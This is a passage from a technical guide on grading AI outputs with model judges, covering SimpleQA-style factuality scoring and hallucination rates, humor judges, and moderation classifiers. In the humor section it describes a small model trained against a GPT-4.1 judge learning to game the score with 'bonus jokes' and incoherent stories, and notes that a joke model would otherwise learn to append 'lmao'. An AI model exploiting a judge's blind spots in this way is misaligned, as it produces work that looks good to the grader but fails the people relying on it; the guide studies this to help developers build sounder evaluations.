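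The size of the gap depends on whether the errors cancel out. If a judge wrongly accepts five answers in 100 and wrongly rejects five others, the score is exactly right. If all ten errors are wrong acceptances, the score is 10 points too high, although agreement is 90% in both cases. A crude scorer can still rank models well if it makes similar errors for every model. The string rule that accepts any output containing a reference answer seems to have done this. Its pi was only 0.64, but its ranking of the nine models correlated at 0.99 with the human ranking, about the same as GPT-4 Turbo's.

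The judges' main weakness was accepting incomplete answers. One question asked for five Tudor monarchs, and the markers counted "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" as wrong because it left out some of the numerals. GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 34% of such underspecified answers and Llama-3 70B only 23%, though both rejected more than 96% of answers that named the wrong person or thing. Among the weaker judges, Llama-2 70B accepted many answers that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure", and several sometimes rejected an answer copied word for word from the reference.

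Newer results don't show the same leniency. In the 2026 study of legal questions described in the previous section, the judge rejected less specific answers that people had accepted. A judge may seem lenient or strict depending on what the human markers count as a complete answer, so the instructions to both should define that. Agreement on easy material can also be higher now, as in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, though the agreement figure in that paper isn't corrected for chance.

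### A third verdict for declining to answer

If a judge has only two verdicts, correct and incorrect, "I don't know" counts the same as a wrong answer. The judge for SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, has three verdicts. It sees the question, the reference answer and the output, and replies with a letter for correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the full prompt.

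An output is correct if it includes the important information in the reference and contradicts none of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference, even in a hedged statement. It is not attempted if it leaves out important information but contradicts nothing. The prompt illustrates this with a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, for which the reference is "Malia and Sasha":

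| Output | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but the model would have to double-check | Correct |
| Malia, Sasha, and Susan | Incorrect |
| Malia | Incorrect |
| He has two children, one is Malia, and the model isn't sure about the other | Not attempted |
| The model doesn't know the names, but he has three children | Incorrect |

The third and fourth outputs give the same name. The third is marked incorrect, presumably because it implies that there is only one child. The judge can't determine this from the written definitions alone, so it depends on the examples.

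Under other rules, the output only has to cover what the question asked, even if the reference contains more, so "San Francisco" is enough when the reference is "San Francisco, California". Small misspellings of names don't matter. Numbers have to match to the last significant figure of the reference, so with a reference of 120k, 115k and 124k are correct and 113k is incorrect. Another example in the prompt contradicts this rule, because it tells the judge to accept 1.75 when the reference for a person's height is 1.73 m.

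Wei and colleagues checked the judge informally by reading 300 graded outputs, 100 for each verdict, and disagreed with two of the grades. In a separate check of the data, a person answered 1,000 of the questions. The judge marked 56 of those answers incorrect, but 15 of the 56 were right. The researchers didn't look for wrong answers among the 944 that the judge accepted. They estimated that about 3% of the questions had problems, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that disagree.

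### From three verdicts to one score

Two figures come directly from the verdicts. "Overall correct" is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and "correct given attempted" leaves out the questions that it declined. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of the two. With c correct, i incorrect and n not attempted, it works out as:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

A wrong answer therefore adds twice as much to the denominator as a declined one, but this penalty is weak. Wei and colleagues point out that a model always gains by guessing when it is at least 50% sure, and it can also gain when it is less sure. Turning a declined question into a guess adds 1 to the denominator and, if the guess is right, 2 to the numerator. Guessing therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. For example, a model with an F-score of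 0.40 gains by guessing when it is only 21% sure.

They also describe an alternative that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −p for a wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above p / (1 + p), which is 50% when p is 1 and 90% when p is 9. The developer has to choose p, but at least the choice is explicit.

The boundary between "not attempted" and "incorrect" can decide which of two models scores higher. In this invented example, each model gets 100 questions. The second row shows what happens if the judge moves ten of model A's answers from "not attempted" to "incorrect".

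| | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 40 | 20 | 40 | 0.500 | 20 |
| **Model A, ten verdicts moved** | 40 | 30 | 30 | 0.471 | 10 |
| **Model B** | 46 | 46 | 8 | 0.479 | 0 |

Model A leads Model B on F-score before the change and trails it afterward, though A's outputs are the same. Both before and after the change, B leads on overall correct and A leads on correct minus incorrect (the alternative score with p = 1).

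Such a change can happen even with a good judge. The original prompt includes an example output suggesting that the children are "either Malia and Sasha", or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia, and labels it incorrect. A revised prompt from 2025 labels a very similar output as not attempted. If ten of model A's answers are lists of this kind, the choice of prompt determines the ranking.

### What SimpleQA Verified repaired

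The revised prompt comes from *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a 1,000-question version of the benchmark by Google researchers. They made most of their cuts for reasons other than wrong labels. The original included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example. The researchers removed near-duplicates, questions that shared a source, and questions whose source websites restrict use by AI companies. They also balanced the topics and answer types.

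This left 1,218 questions, which they checked for conflicting sources. They removed 145 (12%), 101 with non-numeric answers and 44 with numeric ones, and corrected other references where they could. They also fixed dates that were more or less precise than the question required.

The 12% is much higher than the 3% that Wei and colleagues estimated, probably in part because of how the questions were chosen. When Haas and colleagues had to pick among questions, they preferred those that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. Good models tend to "fail" questions whose reference answers are wrong, so preferring hard questions also selects for wrong reference answers. Developers who build a test set from a model's failures run the same risk.

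To find weaknesses in the judge, the researchers had it grade the same outputs ten times with a lot of randomness, then read the outputs on which its verdicts differed most. These included correct answers with extra information, approximate numbers, and polite non-answers. The new prompt tells the judge to grade only the part of the output that answers the question. If an output lists several candidates, the judge grades the one the output settles on. If it settles on none, the verdict is "not attempted", so a list of guesses gets no credit.

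For numbers, they replaced the rule about significant figures with an acceptable range, written into each reference. The reference for the number of UN volunteers in 2019 gives 8,282 with a range of 8,199 to 8,365, which includes 8,333, an answer the original grader rejected. Small counts must still match exactly, while large numbers can have a margin of about 5%. This can be too generous, as with a question that asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 but has a range of 2,006,000 to 2,217,157.

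The new ranges raised the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions. The researchers then dropped 73 easy questions, which lowered the score to 55.6. A change of two or three points on this benchmark can therefore come from the grading rules or the selection of questions.

Two results from 2025 show how much an F-score can hide:

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
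|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 69.1% | 3.1% | 28.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers as Claude Opus 4, but their F-scores were nearly the same. Reporting all three shares makes the difference visible.

Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified* page describes Inspect versions of both benchmarks, with a choice of two scorers. The default scorer makes the judge return its grade through a tool call, like the function call in autoevals. In the "original" scorer, which follows OpenAI's paper, the judge replies A, B or C and the code matches the letter. On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-5 nano's accuracy was 10.8% with the original scorer in September 2025 and 11.0% with the tool-calling scorer in March 2026. The published figure is 10.2%. The way the code reads the verdict made little difference, at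 least for this model. To reproduce published results, developers also have to specify the judge, because otherwise the model under test grades its own answers.

### What a "hallucination rate" measures

AA-Omniscience, a current benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, uses this kind of grader. When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that grading with no penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question. The first version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models had no tools and were told to answer only if confident.

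The judge has four verdicts: correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, "25" counts as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. SimpleQA's original rule on significant figures would make "25" incorrect. The researchers chose a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge because it agreed with manual grading more closely than three alternatives, including GPT-5.

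With c correct, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted, the two main figures are:

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate excludes correct answers. A rate of 60% means that, of the questions the model didn't get right, it answered 60% wrongly and declined or partially answered the rest. The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, is the alternative score from SimpleQA with p set to 1, multiplied by 100.

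The paper's 2025 results show the difference. The share of wrong answers and the approximate index can be calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | about 0 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | about −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | about −6 |

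GPT-5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly as Claude 4.5 Haiku but had a lower index, because it rarely declined to answer. The best model at the time, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of 36.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to version 1.1, which leaves out questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Around the same time, the firm reported hallucination rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November it reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the questions changed, the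 rise from 51% to 59% doesn't show that the newer Astra is worse.

Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest setting, leads the current leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between those figures is the share of all questions it answers incorrectly, about 12%. It gets 21% of questions less than fully right, so its hallucination rate must be roughly 12 / 21, or 57%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, tested on an easier set in 2025, had less than half that rate but answered 22% of questions incorrectly.

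A model's hallucination rate can rise as the model improves. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30, for a rate of 50%. If a new version learns the answers to the 30 declined questions, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong, and its rate rises to 100% even though it gives no more wrong answers. A weak model can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. It probably knows few of the answers and declines most of the questions.

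The hallucination rate also becomes more sensitive to the judge as models improve, because its denominator shrinks. For a model with 79% accuracy, if the judge changes 30 of the 3,000 verdicts from "not attempted" to "incorrect", the net score falls by one point but the hallucination rate rises by almost five.

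## Humor: scoring a property on which people disagree

Autoevals includes a `Humor` scorer, which Braintrust documents in one line: "Test whether an output is funny." Users can choose the judge and set the other usual options, but they can't specify a criterion or an audience. OpenAI Evals defines its version in a short file, `humor.yaml`, which OpenAI's guide to building evals uses as its example for developers writing their own judge. Anyone adopting either scorer should first read its template and score map.

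It's harder to decide what a humor judge should agree with than what a factuality judge should. When two people disagree about a fact, such as the capital of France, at least one of them is wrong, but two people can understand a joke equally well and disagree about whether it's funny without either being mistaken.

### The joke-fruits example

The guide's worked example is an eval called `joke-fruits`, in which a judge scores a model's jokes. A companion run, `joke-fruits-meta`, uses the library's built-in check to compare the judge's verdicts with human ones, which the guide calls "choice" labels. The share of these labels that the judge matches is the "metascore", which should be close to 1.0.

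The guide says, probably as a joke, that it is "pretending that these jokes are actually funny". But the labels do just record what somebody decided to count as funny, so a metascore of 1.0 means only that the judge reproduces those decisions.

Suppose two colleagues label the same 100 jokes as funny or not funny and agree on 70 of them. A judge that gives the same labels as the first colleague has a metascore of 1.0 on the first set of labels and 0.70 on the second. No judge can average more than 0.85 over the two sets, because it must disagree with one colleague on each of the 30 disputed jokes.

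Disagreement on this scale is normal. In *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) had three people choose the funnier joke in 90 pairs. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that can handle more than two raters), was only 0.42. Some of the disagreement follows a pattern. *Humor in Word Embeddings* (2019) sorted people into five groups using only their ratings of how funny individual words were, and some of the groups differed significantly in age or gender.

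### Whose verdict counts as correct

A humor score needs a target, and there are at least three to choose from.

A humor judge can target one person's taste. For example, a comedian might want a judge that sorts draft jokes the way the comedian would. A verdict is then correct if it matches the comedian's opinion, even if other people disagree. The judge needs examples of the comedian's choices because the text of a joke doesn't show whose taste to apply.

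The target can also be the average opinion of a stated audience, such as adult users of a particular app. The judge then has to predict how that group would respond. If the scorer allows only yes or no, "yes" could mean that more than half the group would find the joke funny. One reader who dislikes the joke doesn't show that the judge was wrong, so testing the judge requires ratings from many people and statistical methods that allow for disagreement. An average can fail to distinguish a joke that half the audience loves and half hates from one that everybody finds mildly amusing.

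The third option is expert judgment, which could mean asking professional joke writers either how well a joke is built or how they expect an audience to react. A clever joke on an obscure subject might rate well on construction but badly on expected reaction.

A judge asked only "Is this funny?" has not been told which of these to use. All of them also differ from understanding a joke, which HumorBench tests by grading models' explanations of jokes. A model can explain a pun correctly without being able to predict whether anyone will laugh at it.

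### Guessing one player's pick

*Cards Against LLMs* (Fettach, Bied and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with individual people, using records from an online version of the party game Cards Against Humanity. In each round, a player saw a prompt with a blank and picked the funniest of ten cards to fill it. Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 each played the same 4,947 rounds twice, with the cards in a new random order the second time.

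| Comparison | Share of rounds with the same pick |
|---|---|
| Random choice and the player | 10% |
| A model and the player | 13–18% |
| Choice by card popularity and the player | 19% |
| Two different models | 21–45% |
| The same model on both runs | 50–63% |

Some of the mismatch with players' picks was unavoidable because the models had no information about who was playing. If people choose very differently from the same ten cards, even a perfect model of the average player will miss most individual picks. The records don't show how often two players would agree, so we can't tell how close 18% is to the best achievable result. A statistical model trained on players' choices reached only about 20%, but choosing by popularity still beat all five language models.

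The models agreed with each other more than with the players. A team that checked its humor judge against a second model would therefore see reassuring agreement but learn little about whether the judge matches people. A majority vote among several judges wouldn't help much either if they share the same preferences.

Some of those preferences have little to do with the joke. Grok favored the last card in the list and DeepSeek the third. Every model except GPT-5.2 picked cards about bodily functions and gross-out humor 31% to 40% of the time, compared with 21% for the players. All five models chose political and social cards about half as often as the players did. Fettach and colleagues also tried to predict each model's picks from only the position and topics of the cards, without the prompt with the blank. Their predictions were right in more than a third of rounds for Grok, DeepSeek and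 Gemini, but in only 17% for GPT-5.2.

### Predicting an average rating

Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025) used average ratings as the target in *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, a study of Oogiri, a Japanese comedy game in which players give a funny reply to a topic. In one reply to the topic of a taxi driver who has "awakened", the driver offers to make the traffic jam disappear.

The researchers collected eight replies to each of 200 topics. Three were human replies from the original website, one with the most votes, one with an average number and one with the fewest. Three were language models' attempts at a funny reply. The last two were controls, a serious reply by GPT-4.1 and a popular human reply to an unrelated topic. Four native Japanese speakers rated each reply from 0 to 4 for overall funniness and for five other qualities, including novelty and empathy (how relatable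 the reply was). Three models then rated the replies using the same definitions.

The rank correlation between a model's funniness ratings and people's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.17 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.27 for Claude Sonnet 4. The average ratings show where the judges went wrong:

| Reply | People | GPT-4.1 as judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge |
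|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Human, from a different topic | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| GPT-4.1, serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.62 | 2.90 | 3.20 | 2.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.50 | 2.79 | 3.16 | 2.83 |

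All three judges gave low ratings to the serious replies, so they could tell when a reply wasn't a joke. They were much worse at telling good jokes from bad ones. People rated the most popular human replies 1.33 points above the least popular, while the gap was 0.25 points or less for every judge. The judges gave 2.18 or more to replies from a different topic, which people found the least funny of all. These replies have the form of a joke but make no sense in context, and the judges seem to have responded mainly to the form.

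The other ratings suggest a reason. People's funniness ratings were most closely related to their empathy ratings, while the models' were most closely related to novelty. People gave replies to the wrong topic a fairly high 2.38 for novelty but only 0.73 for empathy.

Some of the low correlation must come from the human ratings, because four people's average rating is a noisy measure of what a larger audience would think. But random noise mostly cancels out in averages over 200 replies, so it can't explain the ratings in the table.

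The judges also overrated jokes by models. GPT-4.1 rated its own replies above the best human ones, while people rated them almost a full point below. A developer using this judge to find out whether a model is funnier than human writers would get the wrong answer. Yet all three judges ranked the three models in the same order as people did, with Gemini first, GPT-4.1 second and Claude third. The gaps were small, so the agreement could be luck. Alternatively, a bias that affects all models about equally may distort comparisons between models less than comparisons with humans.

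### Professional joke writers as the standard

Toplyn and Amir's *JEST* (2026), a benchmark of 80 short texts, reports more favorable results. Each text has an ordinary opening sentence, such as a remark about pajamas designed to look like office wear, followed by a response that may or may not be funny. Seven professional joke writers with more than 120 years of combined television experience rated the texts from 0 (not funny) to 3 (very funny). They were asked to predict the reaction of "an audience of typical American adults" rather than give their own.

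The seven experts disagreed too. Their individual average ratings ranged from 0.35 to 1.74, and they all gave the same rating to only 20% of the texts. Toplyn and Amir based the benchmark on the three writers who used the scale most evenly, who were also among the more generous. This raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.40 to 0.68. By majority vote, the three rated 25% of the texts "not funny", compared with 41% for the full seven. The choice had little effect on how the texts ranked, since the two groups' average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.95.

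In March 2026 Toplyn and Amir tested seven models from the GPT-5 family with a prompt that named the audience and described each rating. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes a rating off by three points nine times as much as one off by one point. GPT-5.1 did best, with 0.74, and the smallest model, GPT-5 nano, scored 0.29. The more expensive GPT-5 pro scored 0.66. Toplyn and Amir suggest it may overthink the jokes, although the margins of error overlap.

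Toplyn and Amir call 0.74 "substantial agreement", but the way they built the benchmark makes that level easier to reach. An AI joke-writing system called Witscript wrote the responses meant to be funny, and ChatGPT wrote the unfunny ones as plausible next sentences with no attempt at humor. The Oogiri study found that models are good at making this distinction.

A calculation shows how far it could take them. The three writers' majority ratings were 0 for 25% of the texts, 1 for 20%, 2 for 20% and 3 for 35%. Suppose a program recognizes every text in the first group and gives all the others a 2. It is then off by one point on 55% of the texts and exactly right on the rest, so its average squared error is 0.55. Ratings with the same frequencies but no relation to the texts would have an average squared error of 2.20. The weighted kappa is therefore:

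1 − 0.55 / 2.20 = 0.75

This program can't tell a weak joke from a great one, but it scores slightly higher than GPT-5.1. Its rank correlation with the benchmark would be about 0.78, the same as GPT-5.1's. GPT-5.1 may well do more than spot non-jokes, but we can't tell from these two figures. Measuring agreement on the jokes alone would be a better test.

The benchmark measures agreement with three experts' predictions of how ordinary Americans would rate the texts. Nobody has checked those predictions by having ordinary Americans rate the texts.

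### Comparing jokes and fitting a judge to votes

The judge might do better than these results suggest if it only had to pick the funnier of two jokes, instead of rating each joke in isolation.

Ajayi and Mitra first had Llama 3.3 70B rate jokes about news headlines on four qualities, such as the strength of the punchline, and combined the ratings into a score out of 100. Of about 12,000 scores, 88.5% were exactly 70. For almost a third of the headlines, every joke got the same score, so the jokes couldn't be ranked. A simple scale from 1 to 20 was little better for ranking, with 83% of the scores between 13 and 16.

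An early prompt for comparing jokes produced ties in about 62% of cases. Ajayi and Mitra then tried GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges on five headlines. Each picked its own joke in 87.5% of the comparisons that included one, so they rejected both models for favoring their own jokes. The evidence that GPT-5 did so is weak, because its jokes also won 84% of comparisons on the same benchmark when Llama was the judge. Gemini's jokes won only 63% with Llama as judge, so Gemini probably did favor its own.

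In their final method, the judge analyzes both jokes by picking from a list of humor mechanisms and common failings, then chooses a winner or declares a tie. They also swap the jokes' order to reduce order effects. On the 90 pairs that three people had judged, Llama's agreement with each person was between 0.43 and 0.46, about the same as the people's agreement with each other (0.33 to 0.45). That is a good result for a fairly old open model, though the sample is small. Llama agreed more with the other judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, than with any of the people, as in the card game.

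Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, fitted a judge to an audience's votes. They had votes from Reddit users, paid raters, and visitors to Humor Arena, a website for comparing AI-written jokes. A language model described how the jokes in each pair differed, and they condensed the descriptions into 17 features, such as wordplay, dark humor and a clear punchline. For each new pair, a language model estimates which joke has more of each feature, and a simple statistical model fitted to the votes determines how much each feature counts.

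The table shows how often each version picked the joke that people preferred. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Judge | Reddit users | Paid raters | Humor Arena visitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to Reddit votes | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Fitted to paid raters' votes | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Fitted to Humor Arena votes | 61% | 61% | 77% |
| Not fitted, asked "which joke is better?" | 41% | 32% | 37% |

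Fitting a judge to votes helps when the votes come from the audience it has to predict. A judge fitted to Reddit votes was right 83% of the time on Reddit jokes but no better than chance for the other two groups. The groups also voted on different jokes, so audience isn't the only difference between them. The judge fitted to the paid raters' votes did better on Reddit votes than on the paid raters' own, which suggests that the paid raters' votes were harder to predict.

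The 32% accuracy in the last row is strange, because reversing every verdict would make the judge right 68% of the time. The judge may have tended to pick the jokes that people disliked, or the researchers may have counted ties and unreadable replies as errors. Tikhonov and Ivanov don't explain the result, so it isn't good evidence that plain comparison is worse than guessing.

The other version of the fitted judge allows a fairer test of comparison, because it scored each joke separately on the same 17 features. It was right 63%, 58% and 45% of the time on the three groups, while the version that compared jokes directly was right 83%, 64% and 77% of the time. Comparison therefore helps, but it doesn't determine whose taste the judge applies. That depends on whose votes are used, so a team that wants to use votes should collect them from its own audience.

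None of these studies tested the models released in the second half of 2026, which may be better judges. Even a better model can't score humor for the developer's intended audience unless the prompt or the training data identifies that audience.

### What happens when a model trains on the score

The judge's errors matter more once someone optimizes for its score. In an informal experiment, a programmer trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write jokes that GPT-4.1 would rate highly. GPT-4.1 scored Qwen's jokes, and the training made the kinds that scored well more likely.

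With the first prompt, GPT-4.1 rated how funny each joke was from 1 to 5, and Qwen soon mostly repeated well-known jokes. The programmer then used a longer prompt that also rewarded originality. Qwen switched to absurd stories and learned to add "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rated favorably. One story with a tiny alien spaceship scored 6/10 for humor and 7/10 for originality.

A third version scored only humor but told GPT-4.1 to take originality into account. Several of the best-scoring jokes were about people scammed by the devil, including one about a timeshare in hell, and the top score was 9 out of 10. The programmer then restarted from an earlier stage of training and got a final winner. It begins with a cat and a laser pointer, moves on to wizardry, a portal to a "Realm of Snacks" and unionizing mice, and ends with a message sent on LinkedIn by accident. The programmer didn't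 find it funny, even though the scores had risen steadily during training.

Readers of the experiment suspected that the judge's prompt was at fault. One asked Claude to rate the winning joke and got 6 out of 10. When the reader added that there would be many jokes, some good and some bad, and that Claude had to be completely honest, Claude lowered the rating to 3 and sensibly criticized the joke's disconnected parts. But another reader tried the same approach and got a 7. A third tried many prompts on OpenAI's models, including one saying that non-sequiturs aren't funny, and couldn't reliably get ratings below 7 or 8 for the experiment's jokes. Changing the prompt can change the score a lot, but none of these readers found a wording that fixed the problem.

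*jokegen2 1t rl*, a published joke-writing model, faced a similar risk in training. Its judge, Qwen3-8B, had a rule against explanations, hedging and signals of laughter. The developer says that without this rule, the model would learn to add something like "lmao" to everything. Such a rule blocks only the tricks that somebody has thought of. A story about unionizing mice, for example, doesn't break it.

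This can happen with any judge-based score. Training finds outputs that the judge rates highly, including some it rates highly by mistake. If a factuality judge gives long answers slightly too much credit, a model trained on its verdicts will tend to write longer answers. Developers can cause the same problem without training, by rewriting a prompt until the score goes up or by generating many outputs and keeping the highest-scoring one. The optimization is weaker in those cases, but the score still becomes less trustworthy the more they select on it.

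Tikhonov and Ivanov also selected jokes by score, using the judge fitted to Humor Arena votes to choose among 50 candidates they generated for each task in a humor-writing competition. Their system came first in English and Chinese and second in Spanish. These rankings are good evidence that the jokes were funny, because they come from votes by people who had no part in selecting the jokes, but they don't show how much of the success came from the judge and how much from the candidates.

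## Moderation: classifiers, policies and rare violations

A moderation scorer checks whether an output breaks a usage policy, for example by containing threats or instructions for a crime. The policy is a written standard, whereas humor scorers often leave the standard to the judge. In autoevals, OpenAI wrote the policy, and the developer can't edit it.

Autoevals lists `Moderation` with LLM judges such as `Humor` and `Factuality`, but the scorer has no template. Braintrust's *Moderation AutoEval missing from automation rules scorer picker* explains that it sends the output directly to OpenAI's moderation service. That service runs a classifier, a model trained on labeled examples to sort content into fixed categories. The classifier doesn't accept instructions or return reasons for its results.

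Promptfoo's moderation check works in much the same way. According to Promptfoo's *Moderation* page, it uses OpenAI's service by default, but developers can switch to Microsoft's Azure Content Safety or to Llama Guard, a language model that Meta fine-tuned for moderation. Azure has four categories, OpenAI has 13 and the latest Llama Guard has 14, including defamation and specialized financial, medical or legal advice. A chatbot that gives personal tax advice could therefore fail with Llama Guard and pass with OpenAI's service, which has no category for such advice. Promptfoo recommends Llama Guard, which it describes as substantially more accurate than OpenAI's service and GPT-4. That comparison is probably old, since it includes GPT-4, and developers can't tell from benchmark accuracy which categories suit their product.

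### From category scores to 0 or 1

OpenAI's service returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag for each category, along with an overall value, `flagged`. In an example from OpenAI's *Moderation* guide, a frame from a war movie scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence. The service flags violence but not graphic violence, and the overall value is true.

Autoevals reduces the classifier's output to one number. By default it uses `flagged`, so a single flagged category decides the result. Developers can instead set their own threshold for the category scores. These scores measure the classifier's confidence that a category applies, not how serious the content is, so an obvious mild insult can score higher than an ambiguous death threat.

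OpenAI's moderation service can flag content that scores below 0.5. In a forum post, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer describes an image that was flagged for violence with a score of 0.35. In the war movie, a higher score of 0.38 for graphic violence went unflagged, so the cut-offs probably differ between categories or have changed over time. A single threshold of 0.5 would let the developer's image through. It would also apply equally to violence and to sexual content involving minors, for which most teams would want a much lower cut-off. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the service and warns that rules based on category scores may need recalibration.

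The direction of the score can also cause mistakes. Comet's evaluation library, Opik, has a metric with the same name that really is an LLM judge. The template on Comet's *Moderation* page lists ten kinds of problem, including spam and profanity, and the judge returns a number from 0 (completely safe) to 1 (extremely unsafe). The template's term for this number is "safety score", although a higher number means more dangerous content. Before combining moderation scores from different libraries, a developer should score one plainly harmless text with each and check whether the result is 0 or 1.

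### Harmful content, refusal and compliance

Braintrust's sample code passes the moderation scorer only the output, without the user's request. The scorer can therefore test whether the output contains harmful content, but many safety tests are about something else, such as whether the model refused or whether it complied with a harmful request. Promptfoo's *Testing and Validating Guardrails* treats moderation results and refusals as separate signals. These three invented cases show how the properties come apart:

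| Request and output | Harmful content in the output | Refusal | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user wants a message calling a coworker a "worthless idiot". The model politely declines, repeating the phrase. | Only as a quotation | Yes | No |
| A user asks how to shoplift. The model says it can't condone theft, then explains how to do it. | Yes | In words only | Yes |
| A user wants a friendly email that tricks customers into sending their passwords. The model writes it. | Hard to see without the request | No | Yes |

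In the first case, the model did what most developers would want, but the classifier may flag the quoted insult. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. If the team reports flags as "unsafe responses", it will count some good refusals as failures. A team with an app for young children might still want the flag because it doesn't want the insult on the screen at all.

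A scorer that looks for refusals could pass the second output because of its opening sentence. The third output could pass a content check because the email reads like ordinary customer service. A judge also needs the request to recognize the email as compliance. Comparing flags for the request and the output doesn't solve this, since an unflagged output after a flagged request could be either a refusal or the friendly email.

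Compliance can be hard to judge even with the full record. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a joint testing exercise on AI agents, includes a case in which the judge recognized that an agent had started a task but still labeled the result an "outright refusal". Asking for each property separately at least makes such errors easier to find. *RedVox* (2026), a study of speech models, uses separate judging steps to label a response safe, controversial or unsafe and to determine whether it is related to the request.

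### Judges that read a policy

A developer whose rules don't match any service's categories can give a judge a written policy. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models made for this purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which never receive the policy. A traditional classifier learns what flagged content has in common from thousands of examples that people labeled under the policy, and it must be retrained when the policy changes. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer supplies the policy along with the content and can change it by editing the text. For example, a gaming forum could use a policy on posts about cheating, and a review site could use one on fake reviews.

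The page *gpt-oss-safeguard*, in the documentation for Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail library, describes one way to connect such a judge. The policy becomes the system message (the standing instructions a model receives before the content), and the library adds an instruction to end the reply with VIOLATION or SAFE. A general model with a rubric can work the same way, much like a closed-QA judge whose criterion is the policy. The policy can also specify how to treat quotations and whether the judge should look for harmful content or compliance.

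This flexibility takes time and computing power, while OpenAI's moderation service is free. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted up to 16% of total compute to safety reasoning. For some subjects, it first runs small, fast classifiers to find relevant content, and a reasoning model reviews only what they find. These demands matter less when evaluating a few thousand outputs than when checking every message on a platform.

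OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracy on three datasets:

| Judge | Right under every policy, internal test | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal judge) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
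| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The scores in the first column understate the judge's accuracy on each policy, because OpenAI gave the judge several policies at once and counted an item as right only if the judge matched the expected label under all of them. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but if there were five and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each. F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flags that are right. ToxicChat consists of real users' messages to a chatbot.

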